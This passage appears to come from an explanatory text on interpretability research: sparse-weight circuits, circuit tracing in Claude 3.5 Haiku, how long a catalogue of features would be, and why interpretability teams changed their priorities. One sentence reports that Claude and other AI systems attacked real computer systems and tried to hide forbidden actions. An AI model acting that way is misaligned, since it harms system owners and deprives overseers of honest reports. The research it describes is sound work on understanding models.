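Developers can try to train a network that is less tangled from the start, rather than untangle a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

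A network whose weights are mostly zero has a much shorter description than its size suggests. Suppose it has a billion weights, of which a million are non-zero. Recording which weights are non-zero takes about 11 bits for each of them, and recording its value takes another 16, so the whole network takes about 27 million bits instead of 16 billion. This may not be the shortest description of what the network does, because an ordinary network with the same ability can be far smaller.

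Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can do a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they deleted as many units as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right choice if the loss uses natural logarithms. A deleted unit always outputs its average value, so it no longer responds to the input. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

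One circuit has 12 units and nine connections, and closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works in two steps:

1. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, copies the second neuron's value from there, and so predicts the matching mark.

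This is a complete account of how the circuit does the task, down to the individual weights. The model still did the task when Gao and colleagues deleted everything outside the circuit, and failed when they deleted only the circuit. But the task uses only nine of the main components' 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the account doesn't cover what the others do on other inputs.

Another circuit computes how deeply nested a Python list is, which determines whether the model closes it with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from all the opening brackets so far and checks whether the average is high enough. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes that nobody had seen. In a very long nested list, the brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average should drop and the model should close too few brackets. An unmatched opening bracket in an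 earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close too many. Both predictions were right, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a match on the original task, because their explanation also held for inputs they hadn't used to find it.

Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they chose these three because they looked simple. The components of the bracket circuit have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, counting some units left out of the simplified account. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

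*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models. Describing a sparse model this way would require an entry for every non-zero weight, and only some of the entries would be readable.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think readable models might become as capable as GPT-3, but not as capable as the best current models. They have also connected sparse models to ordinary ones with layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to output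 the other mark. These results are preliminary, and Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Circuit tracing in Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use. The company's paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. Many of the model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a replacement for them and explain that instead. The replacement has far more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, then draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output.

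*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this on the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation is true but incomplete.

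In another case, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the second line, and suppressing them changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found such signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

These explanations shorten a calculation with billions of weights to a diagram with perhaps a dozen labelled boxes, but they leave a lot out:

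- The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published examples come from these successes.
- Even for those prompts, the researchers say that they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.
- The method takes the attention patterns from the original model and doesn't explain them.
- The replacement doesn't fully match the original, so each graph contains "error nodes" that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these, and they change from prompt to prompt.

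Without the error nodes, the replacement model matches the original poorly. According to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts. By comparison, rounding Qwen3-32B to 8 bits per weight preserved the most likely next token about 95% of the time, but the rounded model is no easier to understand than the original.

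A replacement can also give the right output while misdescribing how the original model computes it. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a short study posted on LessWrong, examines the type of replacement that Anthropic uses. In a toy network with a known algorithm of several steps, the replacement gave correct outputs but described the calculation as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The penalty that keeps the number of active features low had encouraged this error, so a preference for short descriptions made the description of the mechanism less accurate. Tests on the original model, such as swapping Texas for California, are the main protection against such mistakes.

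### One sentence per feature

The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Describing each one in a 15-word sentence would take 450 million words, enough to fill 4,500 books of 100,000 words each. Reading them all at 238 words a minute, day and night, would take 3.6 years.

That catalogue would list only the features. If each feature had ten important connections, reading a sentence about each connection would take another 36 years. The number of possible connections is much larger, since 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs.

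Even this account wouldn't be a faithful explanation, because nobody could recompute the model's outputs from it. The description "responds to mentions of Texas" doesn't include how strongly the feature responds to "Houston" or how much it raises the probability of "Austin". Adding those numbers would turn the catalogue back into something like the replacement model, which still leaves out attention and the error nodes.

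A long catalogue of features can be useful even if nobody reads all of it. People can look up the few features that are active on a prompt, and a program can search all 30 million labels for words such as "deception". This works only if the labels are right, and nobody would understand the model as a whole.

### Should researchers still aim for a complete account?

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has found a complete account of the mechanisms hard to achieve, whereas tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making progress.

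Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with whether networks have short descriptions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their outputs may miss signs of trouble. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team wants to know why, which requires explaining particular incidents. An explanation of one decision can be useful even if most of the model is not understood.

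Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted in December 2025, announces a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where the team can measure its progress. Its first listed author, Neel Nanda, had worked out the dial algorithm.

Others think full understanding is closer than it seems. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to think networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. On his account, poor tools and fixable flaws in older designs made neurons seem to mix concepts more than they did. When he retrained an old image network with a better architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

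Cammarata argues that most neurons in language models that seem to have several functions developed them from a single one. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of what this neuron detects looks arbitrary, but we can describe it briefly once we know how the neuron developed.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's output as separate "poles." From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses are included.

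If he is right, the catalogue would be shorter. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles. At 15 words per pole, that is 49 million words, which would take 143 days of non-stop reading instead of 3.6 years. The catalogue would also describe the network's own neurons, so no replacement model would introduce errors. The sentences would still be too vague to recompute the outputs, and they wouldn't cover attention or the connections between neurons.

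In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, testingthewaters summarises further evidence from Goodfire. In models that use only some of their neurons for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by just 2.9%, and automatic descriptions of neurons helped predict when they would activate. According to the reply, people started this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations.

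Average loss on ordinary text is a weak guide to such situations, as the secret password example showed. Even if only 2% to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B are not yet understood, that is 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and dangerous behaviour could depend on some of them.
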